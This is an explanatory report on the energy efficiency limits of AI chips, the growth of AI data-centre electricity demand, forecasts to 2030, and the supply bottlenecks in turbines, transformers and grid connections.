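Ho and colleagues base their estimate of the number of switches on a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit integers. It needs 368 transistors, which they round down to 300 to allow for a better layout. Typically only about a tenth of a chip's transistors switch in each cycle, so their minimum is 30 switches. Their maximum of 3,000 assumes that control circuits add ten times as many transistors and that few of them sit idle. They took this tenfold overhead from the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes per cycle. If a third of those transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 uses about ten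 times as many per operation as the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

Wire capacitance has stayed near the top of its range since 2007, and the researchers allow for a tenfold improvement. In present chips, the wire charged with each switch is about five times as long as the distance between neighbouring transistor gates. Under the industry's roadmap, that distance shrinks from 48 nanometres to 38 by 2037, which gives the upper figure of 190 nanometres for the wire's length. The lower figure assumes gates only 2.5 nanometres apart.

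The researchers left out leakage because it is negligible in transistors with fins. A chip the size of an H100 would lose about 0.01 watts to leakage with these transistors, whereas it could lose about 520 watts with older flat ones.

They then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges and calculated the result for each draw. The geometric mean was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, or about 0.2 femtojoules per operation, and one standard deviation was a factor of five. To compare this with the H100, they converted it to 16-bit operations. The work of multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so they divided by 16 and got 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. One standard deviation either way gives a factor of about 40 to 1,000, which Ho and colleagues summarise as 50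 to 1,000. Even if their model is right, the true limit has roughly a one in three chance of lying outside that range.

I would expect the true limit to be below their central figure, for reasons that come from the inputs.

The wire lengths cover only the arithmetic circuits and exclude the distance data travels to and from memory. The middle of the voltage range is about 0.24 volts, but *Toward Attojoule Switching Energy in Logic Transistors* (Datta, Chakraborty and Radosavljevic, 2022), which the researchers cite, puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts. Using that minimum, with the other inputs at their middle values, would lower the ceiling by a factor of about 2.6. Very low voltages also require lower transistor thresholds, which would bring leakage back. The middle value for the energy of a transistor switch is 0.17 attojoules, less than half of the 100 kT floor for reliable logic.

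### How much of the room newer chips have used

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, went into production in 2026. Nvidia lists its speed as 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 17.5 × 10¹⁵ with 8-bit and 35 × 10¹⁵ with 4-bit. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, report that it draws 1,800 to 2,300 watts, depending on the setting. The table compares it with the H100 and with the B200, the generation between them, using the B200 figures of the cloud company Verda. All figures are in trillions of operations per joule:

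| Number format | H100 | B200 | Rubin | Central estimate of the limit | Room left after Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.7–2.2 | 290 | 130–170 times |
| 8-bit | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.6–9.7 | 1,200 | 120–150 times |
| 4-bit | none | 9 | 15–19 | 4,700 | 240–310 times |

The higher Rubin figures assume that the chip keeps its full speed at 1,800 watts, which it probably doesn't.

With 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only 1.2 to 1.6 times as efficient as the H100. That is a gain of 5–12% a year over about four years, far below the 40% trend for leading chips. With 8-bit numbers, the gain is 28–36% a year. The gains differ because Nvidia chose to double the width of Rubin's matrix circuits for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones.

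Comparing different number formats gives a very different answer. Rubin's 4-bit figure is 11 to 14 times the H100's 16-bit figure, which would suggest that chips had already covered most of the distance to a 50-fold limit. Nvidia also advertises 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for 4-bit inference, but Rubin approaches that speed only when it can skip many numbers because they are zero.

Useful output per joule can still rise after operations per joule reach a limit. Nvidia projects that Rubin systems will produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, although their 4-bit operations per joule only roughly double. Faster memory and networking can account for some of the difference by keeping the arithmetic circuits busier. Developers can also reduce the number of operations needed to produce each token.

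### Why other estimates leave less room

Frank and Edwards (2023), in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, estimate that conventional transistors can become only about ten times more efficient. The industry's roadmap includes a twofold improvement by 2037, and they think roughly another fourfold improvement is possible before thermal noise becomes a problem.

Frank and Edwards disagree with Ho and colleagues partly about physics. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' range, a switch uses about 200 times less energy than a modern transistor. Frank and Edwards think this can't be achieved, because thermal noise limits each transistor channel separately, and a logic gate uses 30 to 40 times as much energy as its channels. The rest of the energy goes into charging wires, the inputs of the next gates and unwanted capacitance within the gate.

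The estimates also differ in what they count. Frank and Edwards's factor of ten covers devices alone, which have supplied only about half of past progress. They compared two supercomputers that each led the world ranking and found that Frontier, in 2022, did about 41,600 times as much work per joule as ASCI Red did in 1997. Better devices accounted for a factor of 200, and better system design for a further factor of 208.

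A rough calculation brings the two estimates closer together. Arithmetic takes about a fifth of an H100's energy, so a design that eliminated every other use would be five times as efficient. Multiplying that by Frank and Edwards's factor of 8 to 10 gives 40 to 50, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' range. No real design could eliminate every other use, though more efficient arithmetic circuits might offset some of the remaining energy use. For a fixed number format, a factor of about 50 therefore seems more realistic than 200.

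*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the floor for CMOS at about 100 femtojoules per operation, a third figure that is harder to defend. It cites Ho and colleagues as one of two sources, but their central figure is 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. Rubin already uses 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, and Dally's test chip used about 10. According to Mamaluy and colleagues, the most efficient digital circuits for an 8-bit multiply-and-add now use about 100 femtojoules, so the figure better describes current engineering than a physical limit.

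### How long the improvement could last

If efficiency grows by a fraction g each year, a factor F lasts ln F ÷ ln(1 + g) years. The table uses the 40% trend and the 14–18% that better transistors alone would probably provide:

| Room for improvement | Years at 40% a year | Years at 14–18% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 | 14–18 |
| 50 times | 12 | 24–30 |
| 200 times | 16 | 32–40 |
| 1,000 times | 21 | 42–53 |

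Counting from 2023, the 40% trend would reach the 50-fold limit in about 2035, the 200-fold limit in 2039 and the 1,000-fold limit in 2044. Progress will probably slow before it reaches a limit, so chips could fall behind the trend well before those dates. The US Department of Energy's roadmap targets a 100-fold improvement in ten years, or 58% a year.

For the rest of this decade, how fast chips improve therefore matters more than how efficient they can eventually become. The possible gains are still small compared with AI's growth. If compute for frontier training kept growing fourfold a year on a constant power supply, a 200-fold gain in efficiency would sustain less than four years of growth, and a 1,000-fold gain would sustain five.

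### Alternatives to conventional chips

These limits assume that circuits are digital and turn all their switching energy into heat. Engineers have built several kinds of chip for which one of those assumptions is false, but their measured efficiency gains are much smaller than projected.

Reversible computing recovers energy that an ordinary circuit would lose as heat. An ordinary circuit charges a wire by connecting it to the full supply voltage at once, which turns half of the energy drawn into heat. If the supply voltage rises gradually over a time t, the loss is about C × V² × (RC ÷ t), where C is the wire's capacitance, V is the final supply voltage and R is the resistance of the path. Doubling t halves the loss, until the extra leakage outweighs the saving. The circuit can then return most of the charge to the supply if its logic keeps enough information to run backwards.

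The London company Vaire Computing tested a chip of this type, Ice River, in August 2025. It used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy-recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder circuit, equivalent to a 29% saving. Vaire's co-founder Hannah Earley told eeNews Europe that the company had kept the logic simple and concentrated on the power supply. Lowering an ordinary chip's voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts saves more energy than Ice River did.

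The projected gains are far larger. Frank and Edwards's simulations show gains of 100 to 400 times over conventional circuits, before counting the extra circuitry that reversible logic needs, and FirstPrinciples reports theoretical estimates of up to 4,000 times. Frank now works at Vaire, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that conventional chips are near their limit. Slow switching is a serious drawback for AI, because a data centre would need more chips to do the same work.

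Analogue chips avoid most of the switching. They store each number of an AI model as the conductance of a memory cell. Applying a voltage to a cell produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents from cells that share a wire add up, so the memory itself does the multiplication and addition. According to Katti and colleagues, IBM's research chip HERMES does 2.5 trillion operations per joule in its precise mode and 9.8 trillion in a less precise one. The H100 does 2.8 trillion with 8-bit numbers, and Rubin does 7.6 to 9.7 trillion. HERMES uses an older manufacturing process, so a newer version could be more efficient, but HERMES's memory cells vary too much and hold too little data.

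Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by sending signals only when something changes. Intel's Loihi 2 does about 15 trillion operations per joule, which is up to twice as many as Rubin does with 8-bit numbers, if the operations are comparable. But it does only 34 trillion operations a second, so matching one Rubin chip would take about 500 of them. Most neuromorphic chips consist of ordinary CMOS transistors and share their limits, as Mamaluy and colleagues point out. They save energy by doing fewer operations, which helps with a sensor whose input rarely changes, but much less with the dense arithmetic of training a large model.

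The brain is weaker evidence for this approach than people often think. Frank and Edwards estimate that it uses about 29 femtojoules each time a signal crosses a synapse, roughly half the energy Rubin uses for a 4-bit operation. Sharma counts the brain's operations differently and gets 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, about 3 to 300 times Rubin's figure.

Photonic chips compute with light, which can pass through an optical circuit with little loss. But memory is still electronic, so the chip has to convert numbers into light and back. A fair comparison with the H100's 700 femtojoules has to include the energy used by the lasers and converters as well as the optical circuit. Light has a clearer advantage in moving data between chips, which is what TSMC's optical parts do.

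Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance and can switch with very little energy. Tang and colleagues simulated superconducting NAND gates that used roughly 10 to 100 times the thermodynamic minimum, but haven't built the gates. Such circuits typically run at about 4 kelvin, where this minimum is 75 times smaller than at room temperature because it is proportional to temperature. Cooling cancels that advantage, because even a perfect refrigerator needs 74 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4 kelvin to 300, and real refrigerators need several times more. A superconducting computer can therefore save energy only if its circuits work much closer to the thermodynamic minimum than ordinary ones do.

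## How fast AI's demand for power is growing

The power needed to train the largest AI models doubles about once a year, and so does the size of the largest AI site. Total electricity use is growing more slowly. AI-focused data centres used about 50% more in 2025 than in 2024, and data centres of all kinds used 17% more. So the claim that AI's demand doubles in about a year is right for some quantities and far too high for others. Four of them are easy to confuse:

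| Quantity | Latest figure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power for one frontier training run | 100–150 MW (2025) | 2.2 times | 10–11 months |
| Largest AI site, computing equipment only | 1,246 MW (November 2026) | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Capacity of all AI data centres | about 30 GW (end of 2025) | roughly 2 times | about a year |
| Electricity used by all data centres | 485 TWh (2025) | 1.17 times | 4.4 years |

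### From one training run to all data centres

A training run's power is the peak demand of the chips that train one model, plus cooling and other overheads. EPRI puts the largest runs of 2025 at 100–150 MW and found that the power of the largest runs had grown by a factor of about 2.2 each year since 2018.

The largest site is Colossus 2 in Memphis, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates that its computing equipment can draw 1,246 MW. In early November 2026, the largest was still the site that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). These estimates are based on satellite images, permits and company statements, and about one in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. A site's capacity is also a poor guide to the size of any training run, because the owner can divide the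 site among many jobs and customers.

Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Power therefore grew 2.3-fold a year and computing capacity 3.3-fold, so computing per watt at the record sites rose about 43% a year, close to the 40% trend for leading chips. Computing per watt differs a lot between sites. New Carlisle has 83% of Colossus 2's power but only 55% of its computing capacity.

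Construction plans suggest that the record will grow more slowly. The largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be more than 4,000 MW by then. Growth from 1,246 to 2,263 MW over that period would mean doubling about every 21 months. But the tracker includes planned sites only once construction has started, so a larger one could still appear.

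Epoch AI estimated the power demand of all AI data centres by multiplying the number of AI chips sold since 2022 by their rated power, then by 2.5 to account for the rest of the site. The result for the end of 2025 was about 30 GW, nearly the peak demand of New York State. Actual use was lower, because the estimate assumes that every chip was installed and running at full power. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives about 21 GW for 2025, more than four times the figure for 2023, which also implies at least one doubling a year.

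AI's electricity use has grown less than its capacity. The IEA puts the rise in use at 50% in 2025, counting whole data centres that focus on AI. Different definitions may explain some of the gap, and part of it may arise because chips sit unused for months until a building is finished and new sites fill up gradually.

Data centres of all kinds used 485 TWh in 2025, or 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh the world used according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that by 2030 AI-focused sites will triple their use, conventional ones will increase theirs by 40%, and the total will reach 950 TWh. It follows that AI-focused sites used about 170 TWh in 2025 and conventional ones about 315 TWh. AI-focused sites therefore drew about 19 GW on average, or 0.6% of the world's electricity.

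### Why training power doubles each year

When compute grows fourfold in a year, the power needed grows only about 2.3 times, because runs also get longer and chips more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, extra power accounted for 59% of the growth in compute, more efficient chips for 24% and longer runs for 17%.

According to EPRI, OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90–100 days on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and xAI trained Grok 3 for about 120 days at a site with a peak of about 150 MW. Grok 3 took about 20 times as much computation. It used 6.8 times as much power for about 1.26 times as long, which accounts for a factor of 8.6. The remaining factor of 2.3 must have come from chips that did more computation per joule and from better use of them.

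The inputs to this calculation are uncertain. The estimate that chip efficiency improves by 40% a year is based on only nine widely used chips, and a study of 47 chips found 26%. Training runs for the ten largest models at any time have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018, twice as fast as those for notable models in general. If compute grew 4.2-fold a year, runs lengthened by 50% and chips became 40% more efficient, power demand would double each year.

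EPRI expects training runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year to 2030, because a developer who trains for too long falls behind competitors. At 15% a year, a 100-day run would grow to 200 days by 2030. EPRI expects efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year, with the upper end including a one-time doubling from the switch to 8-bit numbers. Combined with compute growth of 3.6 to 4.9 times a year, these ranges give a central estimate that power demand will grow 2.6 times a year, with a likely range of 2.2 to 2.9. A single run would then need 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

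This forecast extends a trend in compute that may already be weakening. At fourfold growth a year from Grok 3, which came out in February 2025, the largest training run at the end of 2026 would take more than 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than a quarter of Grok 3's compute. The largest run in the world may still be on trend, since one company's typical models don't set the record, though a leading developer has evidently stayed competitive without following the trend.

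### Why cheaper answers haven't lowered the total

A 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, according to Ostrovsky. A microwave uses more in ten seconds. ChatGPT had roughly 1 billion weekly users in June 2026. If each sent ten such prompts every day, the prompts would use about 2.2 TWh a year, a little over 1% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. The IEA similarly estimates that answering every conventional internet search with a simple AI query would use less than 4 TWh a year.

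The energy needed for a given task has also been falling at least tenfold a year. Chips improve by only 40% a year, so the remaining factor of about seven has to come from software, such as smaller models that can do the work of older, larger ones and programs that keep the chips busier.

Total use rises anyway because it depends on three things:

**total energy = users × tasks per user × energy per task**

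The main AI providers reported that their active users tripled over the past year. The tasks have also changed. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and agents call a model repeatedly while they write software or search the web. These uses and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text reply.

A few heavy tasks can cancel a large saving in energy per request. Suppose 100 users each send one simple request that takes one unit of energy. A year later each request takes 0.1 units, so the total has dropped from 100 units to 10. Then one of the users gives an agent a job instead, and the job takes 1,000 times as much energy as a simple request. That job uses 100 units and raises the total to about 110, more than the original 100.

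Figures for energy per query are a poor guide to AI's total energy use because they cover the kind of request that uses the least energy, and developers keep adding kinds that use more.

### The rebound effect

When something becomes more efficient, it usually becomes cheaper to use, so people use more of it and lose part of the expected saving. Economists call this the rebound effect:

**rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)**

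If a more efficient car is expected to save 100 litres of fuel a year, but its owner drives more and saves only 80, the rebound is 20%. When the rebound exceeds 100%, efficiency increases total use. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this in 1865, when he argued that better steam engines had raised Britain's coal consumption. People often say that AI is a modern case.

The figures for 2025 seem at first to show a rebound effect. Energy per task fell to a tenth of its earlier level, so AI's electricity use would have fallen by 90% if its workload had stayed the same. It rose by 50% instead, a rebound of 156%. With each task using a tenth of the energy, AI must have done about 15 times as much work.

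But the calculation attributes all of that growth to efficiency, and some of it would have happened anyway. If the amount of work would have grown more than 1.5 times without any improvement in efficiency, then efficiency held electricity use down. The number of users alone tripled. Some came because efficient models made free chatbots affordable to offer, and others because the models had become more useful, but nobody has separated the two groups. The estimate is also rough because AI-focused data centres do training as well as inference.

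There is some evidence that greater efficiency leads to more computing. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted attention for training models with about a tenth of the compute that similar American models had needed. EPRI notes that every large American cloud company then announced a substantial increase in AI investment for the year. This is weak evidence that efficiency caused the increase, because the companies were already competing with each other and might have spent the money anyway.

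A lower energy bill, the usual cause of rebound, can hardly be important here because electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI. An answer gets cheaper mainly when it needs less time on an expensive chip. Better software saves both chip time and energy, so it can cause a large rebound, whereas a chip that only saves energy barely changes the price.

Where power is scarce, an operator with a 40 MW connection who installs chips twice as efficient will normally use the full 40 MW again and do twice the computing. The extra computing uses all the electricity that the new chips could have saved, which is a rebound of 100%. AI therefore probably has a large rebound, but no one has proven that efficiency has raised its total electricity use above what it would otherwise have been.

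### Projections for 2030

The IEA projects that data centres worldwide will use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of global electricity. Its projection a year earlier was 945 TWh, as *The IEA Weighs in* points out, so the forecast barely changed despite a huge jump in planned investment. In its November 2026 outlook, the IEA raised the projection slightly, to 1,000 TWh, with AI responsible for about 75% of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

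The forecast changed so little because the IEA expects shortages of turbines, transformers, grid connections, memory and chip packaging to slow construction. If AI-focused use triples in five years, it will grow by about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. The 950 TWh figure estimates how much electricity data centres will be able to use given these shortages, so it isn't evidence that the grid can meet demand.

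Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's forecast for the United States makes no such allowance. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the country's data centres will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of its electricity, up from 192 TWh and 4.7% in 2024. The full range is 521 to 843 TWh, or 9.5–15.3%. The ends of the range come from setting every uncertain input to its lowest or highest value at once, so actual use is unlikely to be near either end unless all the errors are in the same direction.

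EPRI's 2026 scenarios for the United States run from about 390 to 800 TWh, or 9–17% of the country's electricity use. Its percentages look higher than the laboratory's, even though its terawatt-hours are lower, because it divides by a smaller total. EPRI's numbers imply that the whole country will use about 4,300–4,700 TWh in 2030, whereas Smith and colleagues use an industry forecast of about 5,500 TWh, in which everything other than data centres grows by 24% from 2024. If that other demand didn't grow, the same 649 TWh would be about 14% of the total. Forecasts in terawatt-hours are therefore safer to compare than percentages.

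The laboratory's figure also conflicts with the international one, because it would give the United States 68% of the world's 950 TWh, compared with about 45% in recent years. In its 2025 report the IEA projected only about 430 TWh for the United States. Adding Smith and colleagues' US figure to the IEA's projection for the rest of the world gives a global total of more than 1,150 TWh in 2030.

Some forecasters project power demand directly from the growth of AI chips. EPRI started from 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and applied growth of 64% a year, based on sales of Nvidia chips, or 70%, based on how fast chip production could expand. That gives 120 or 140 GW in 2030. The ITU reports that the research organisation RAND projected up to 327 GW. A different starting point could explain most of the gap, since growth of 64% a year from 30 GW at the end of 2025 leads to about 360 GW five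 years later.

Such a figure is hard to reconcile with the expected pace of data-centre construction. The world's data centres, including those not used for AI, now have a capacity of about 120 GW, and the IEA's main scenario adds another 120 GW by 2030, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. AI alone would need more power than all of these data centres combined.

### What shipment models and project counts miss

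Smith and colleagues built their forecast from equipment sales, in four steps:

1. They take the number of servers shipped each year, past and forecast, and count each AI server as running for five years.
2. They estimate how much power an average server of each type draws over a year.
3. They add the electricity used by storage and networking equipment.
4. They multiply by PUE to include cooling and losses.

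The second step depends on how busy the servers are:

**average power = working power × workload + idle power × (1 − workload)**

Workload here means the share of a server's maximum computing capacity that is in use. Smith and colleagues assume a workload of 80% for AI training. They assume only 20% for inference by 2030, because operators install enough servers for the busiest hours and many are idle at other times. They also assume that an idle server draws 20% of its rated power.

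On these assumptions, the eight-H100 server that Newkirk and colleagues measured would average 6.6 kW in training and 3.2 kW in inference, with half of the inference figure drawn while the server is idle. Raising both the workload and the idle power to 30% increases the inference average to about 4.5 kW. This change adds 133 TWh to the national forecast for 2030, more than any other single change the researchers tested.

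Nobody has good measurements of either number. Some industry experts suggested to the researchers that idle power could be as high as 50% of the rating in commercial use, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chip company, however, confirmed the 20% figure. Epoch AI's site data point to higher use, with large AI data centres typically consuming 60–80% of their capacity on average, whereas the laboratory's assumptions imply that servers will use under 40% of their rated power in 2030. Site capacity and server ratings aren't quite the same measure, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that 649 TWh could be too low.

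Other weaknesses of shipment models could make the forecast too high:

- Chip buyers place orders six months to two years ahead, so the figures for later years are guesses about sales. Analysts have cut their forecasts of the number of AI chips shipped in 2030 by as much as half, though they now expect each chip to be larger and more expensive.
- For custom chips such as Google's, the researchers only had worldwide numbers, and they assumed that all of them go to the United States.
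- A chip that someone has bought may not have a powered building to go into. The model leaves out the availability of grid power.

Adding up the projects that developers have announced or requested grid connections for gives much larger numbers. In the United Kingdom, about 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Plans in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland also far exceed what the grids there can support.

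Duplicate applications cause part of the excess. A developer who wants one 500 MW site doesn't know which utility can connect it first, so it may apply in three places and withdraw two applications later. Until then, the project adds 1,500 MW to the queues. Other applicants have no customer or financing and hope to sell the connection. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) forecasts that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned power, so only 25% of the planned total will be used. This is a judgement by industry analysts, and the figure is probably a little low, because sites that fall short of their plans will still use some power.

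Even for real projects, operators usually request more capacity than they use, because they want a safety margin and fill their buildings gradually. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, so their 649 TWh corresponds to 74 GW of average demand but 148 GW of connections. A planner who treated requested capacity as constant demand would therefore overestimate demand by about a factor of two, even after removing duplicate requests.

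Project counts can also underestimate demand, because they leave out many small sites, new AI servers in old buildings and anything planned for later years.

Counting what already exists avoids most of these problems. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, including overheads. Asianet Newsable reports that the IEA's satellite survey of 93 large AI sites found 17 GW of capacity in September 2026, ten times as much as two years earlier. The survey puts their capacity at about 50 GW once they are complete. The tenfold rise exaggerates AI's overall growth, because hardly any purpose-built AI sites existed at the start, but the 33 GW still to come is a more reliable figure than any from a connection queue.

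### The failed forecast of 1999

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet already used 8% of American electricity and that half of the grid would power the digital economy within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the 8% figure about eight times too high. Huber and Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer with its accessories draws 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. In 2017, well after the predicted date, American data centres used roughly 60–80 TWh, or less than 2% of the country's electricity.

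The first reason the forecast failed is that its starting point was wrong. Today's starting points are better because researchers can combine sales records, measurements and satellite images. But people can still make the same kind of mistake by treating a chip's rated power or a site's capacity as the power it actually uses.

Efficiency also improved more than many people expected, as companies moved their servers from small, badly cooled rooms into large data centres and ran several programs on machines that had been mostly idle. Those savings are mostly unavailable to AI. According to Smith and colleagues, the average PUE (a facility's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment) was 1.55 for American data centres in 2018, but 1.145 for AI facilities in 2024. Eliminating all remaining overhead would save less than 13% of the AI facilities' electricity. Transistors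 are also improving more slowly than they were then.

American data centres used 14% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023, and Smith and colleagues estimate increases of 22% for 2025 and 29% for 2026, mostly from equipment that customers had already bought or ordered.

Funding is a more likely reason for today's forecasts to fail. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and expected to invest 75% more in 2026. According to the IEA, they can no longer pay for all the data centres out of their own funds. If lenders and shareholders lost confidence, chip orders would drop within months, and so would the forecasts for 2030.

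## How long new power takes to build, and how fast AI moves

A developer who orders a large gas turbine in the United States today will wait four to six years for it, then need about another year to build the power plant. An AI data centre of similar size takes one to four years to build. If AI's demand for power doubled every year for six years, it would grow 64-fold and equal more than half of the electricity the world now uses. Demand will have to grow more slowly than that, but nobody knows by how much, and companies have to order equipment years before they find out.

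### From application to operation

Suppose a company wants to build a gas-fired power plant that will supply a data centre through the public grid. It goes through six steps:

1. It finds a site near a gas pipeline and gets permits for construction and air pollution.
2. It applies to the grid operator for a connection. Under rules that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) adopted in 2023, it must control 90% of the site before it can apply.
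3. The grid operator studies how the plant would change the flow of power and which lines and substations would need upgrades. If the company accepts the cost, the two sign a connection agreement.
4. The company orders the turbine and the transformers.
5. It builds the plant. This can take as little as a year, according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from a Washington think tank.
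6. The utility finishes the upgrades and connects the plant.

The opening date depends on whichever item takes longest. The company can save years by ordering a turbine while the grid study is still running, but it may end up with a turbine and no grid connection.

| | Time needed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 1–3.6 years | start of construction to 1 GW |
| Small gas turbine | 1.5–3 years | order to delivery |
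| Large transformer | 2.5–4 years | order to delivery |
| Large gas turbine | 4–6 years | order to delivery |
| Solar, wind or battery project | about 5 years | permits, grid study and construction |
| Transmission line | about 10 years | whole project |
| New nuclear reactors | until the mid-2030s | first significant supply |

The data-centre range comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. xAI is at the fast end, with a projected 12 months for Colossus 2. The range makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is, because Epoch AI starts counting when construction begins, while the figure for solar, wind and batteries includes permits and grid studies, which data centres also need. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, developers wait up to seven years for power, according to CSIS.

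The figures for transmission lines and for solar, wind and battery projects come from *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, which also reports that the utility AEP Ohio had to pause all new data-centre connections. Most of the five years goes on permits and studies, because workers can install solar panels and batteries quickly once they have permission.

Nuclear power can add little this decade. CSIS says owners could restart three closed American reactors, which total about 2.2 GW, but the others are too far into decommissioning. Upgrades to running reactors could add about 3 GW. Developers plan to finish the first reactors of several new designs around 2030, but CSIS expects the designs to need years of adjustment before anyone builds them in large numbers.

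### Transformers

A power plant needs a step-up transformer to raise its output to the high voltage of the transmission grid, and a data centre needs other transformers to bring the voltage back down. The average wait for a transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 weeks in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*. POWER Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* puts the wait in mid-2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for step-up units. The wait for large power transformers was ten weeks shorter than a quarter earlier, but pv magazine USA reported in May 2026 that the largest units took up to four years to arrive.

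Demand for step-up transformers rose by 274% between 2019 and 2025, and manufacturers are now expanding. Hitachi Energy is spending $457 million on a factory in Virginia that should be the largest US plant for big transformers by 2028, and Siemens Energy expects to start production at a new plant in North Carolina in early 2027.

Patrick Tarver, a broker interviewed by POWER Magazine, denies that there is a shortage. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because they buy only from familiar manufacturers. Tarver has an interest in saying this because he earns a commission on such sales, and the magazine could not confirm his claims. But utilities do buy only from approved suppliers, partly for good reasons such as testing and cybersecurity, so some buyers could probably shorten the wait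 by approving more.

### The turbine shortage

A gas turbine burns gas and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that drive a generator. Buyers around the world ordered 58 GW of turbines in 2024 and 100 GW in 2025, according to industry figures in The Vanguard USA (2026). Factories can make only 60–70 GW a year, Reuters reported in November 2026, so the backlog grows by 30–40 GW each year that orders stay at the 2025 level. Orders have risen most abruptly in the United States, where manufacturers booked 51 GW of large turbines in 2025, compared with an average of less than 10 GW a year over the past two decades (Luckow, 2026, *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle*).

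The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait at about two years in 2021 and almost five in 2025. One of its analysts told Reuters that an American delivery now takes six years on average. But the same analyst said buyers and manufacturers are mostly discussing deliveries in 2030 and 2031, four to five years away, so six years is probably near the upper end for a new order.

AI causes only part of the shortage. The investment bank Jefferies estimates that American data centres account for nearly 17 GW of turbine demand in 2026, about a sixth of the world's orders, though it thinks this could more than triple by 2028. Siemens Energy puts the market without data centres at 70–80 GW a year, much of it from countries that are switching from coal to gas, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). That non-data-centre demand alone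 would slightly exceed what turbine factories can make.

GE Vernova has the longest list of customers. GE Vernova (2026) reported that it had 62 GW under contract in September 2025 and 116 GW in mid-2026. By the end of September 2026 it had 122 GW, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). These totals combine firm orders with reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule until the customer places an order. The company plans to make 30 GW a year by 2030, and even at that rate 122 GW would take about four years to produce.

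In December, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said he expected at least 150 GW under contract by the end of 2027, including at least 90 GW of firm orders. According to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026), he said the company would then effectively have sold everything it can make through 2032. That fits the production target of 30 GW a year, at which 150 GW would take five years to make.

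Siemens Energy took orders for 15 GW of gas turbines in the quarter that ended in June 2026 and shipped 6 GW. At that rate of shipment, its firm backlog of 69 GW would take nearly three years to clear. This agrees with the lead times of "three years or more" that executives gave, according to Penrod (2026), in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*. A new customer will usually wait longer than that, because others have already reserved places. Including reservations, the company expected 90–100 GW of commitments by the end of its fiscal year.

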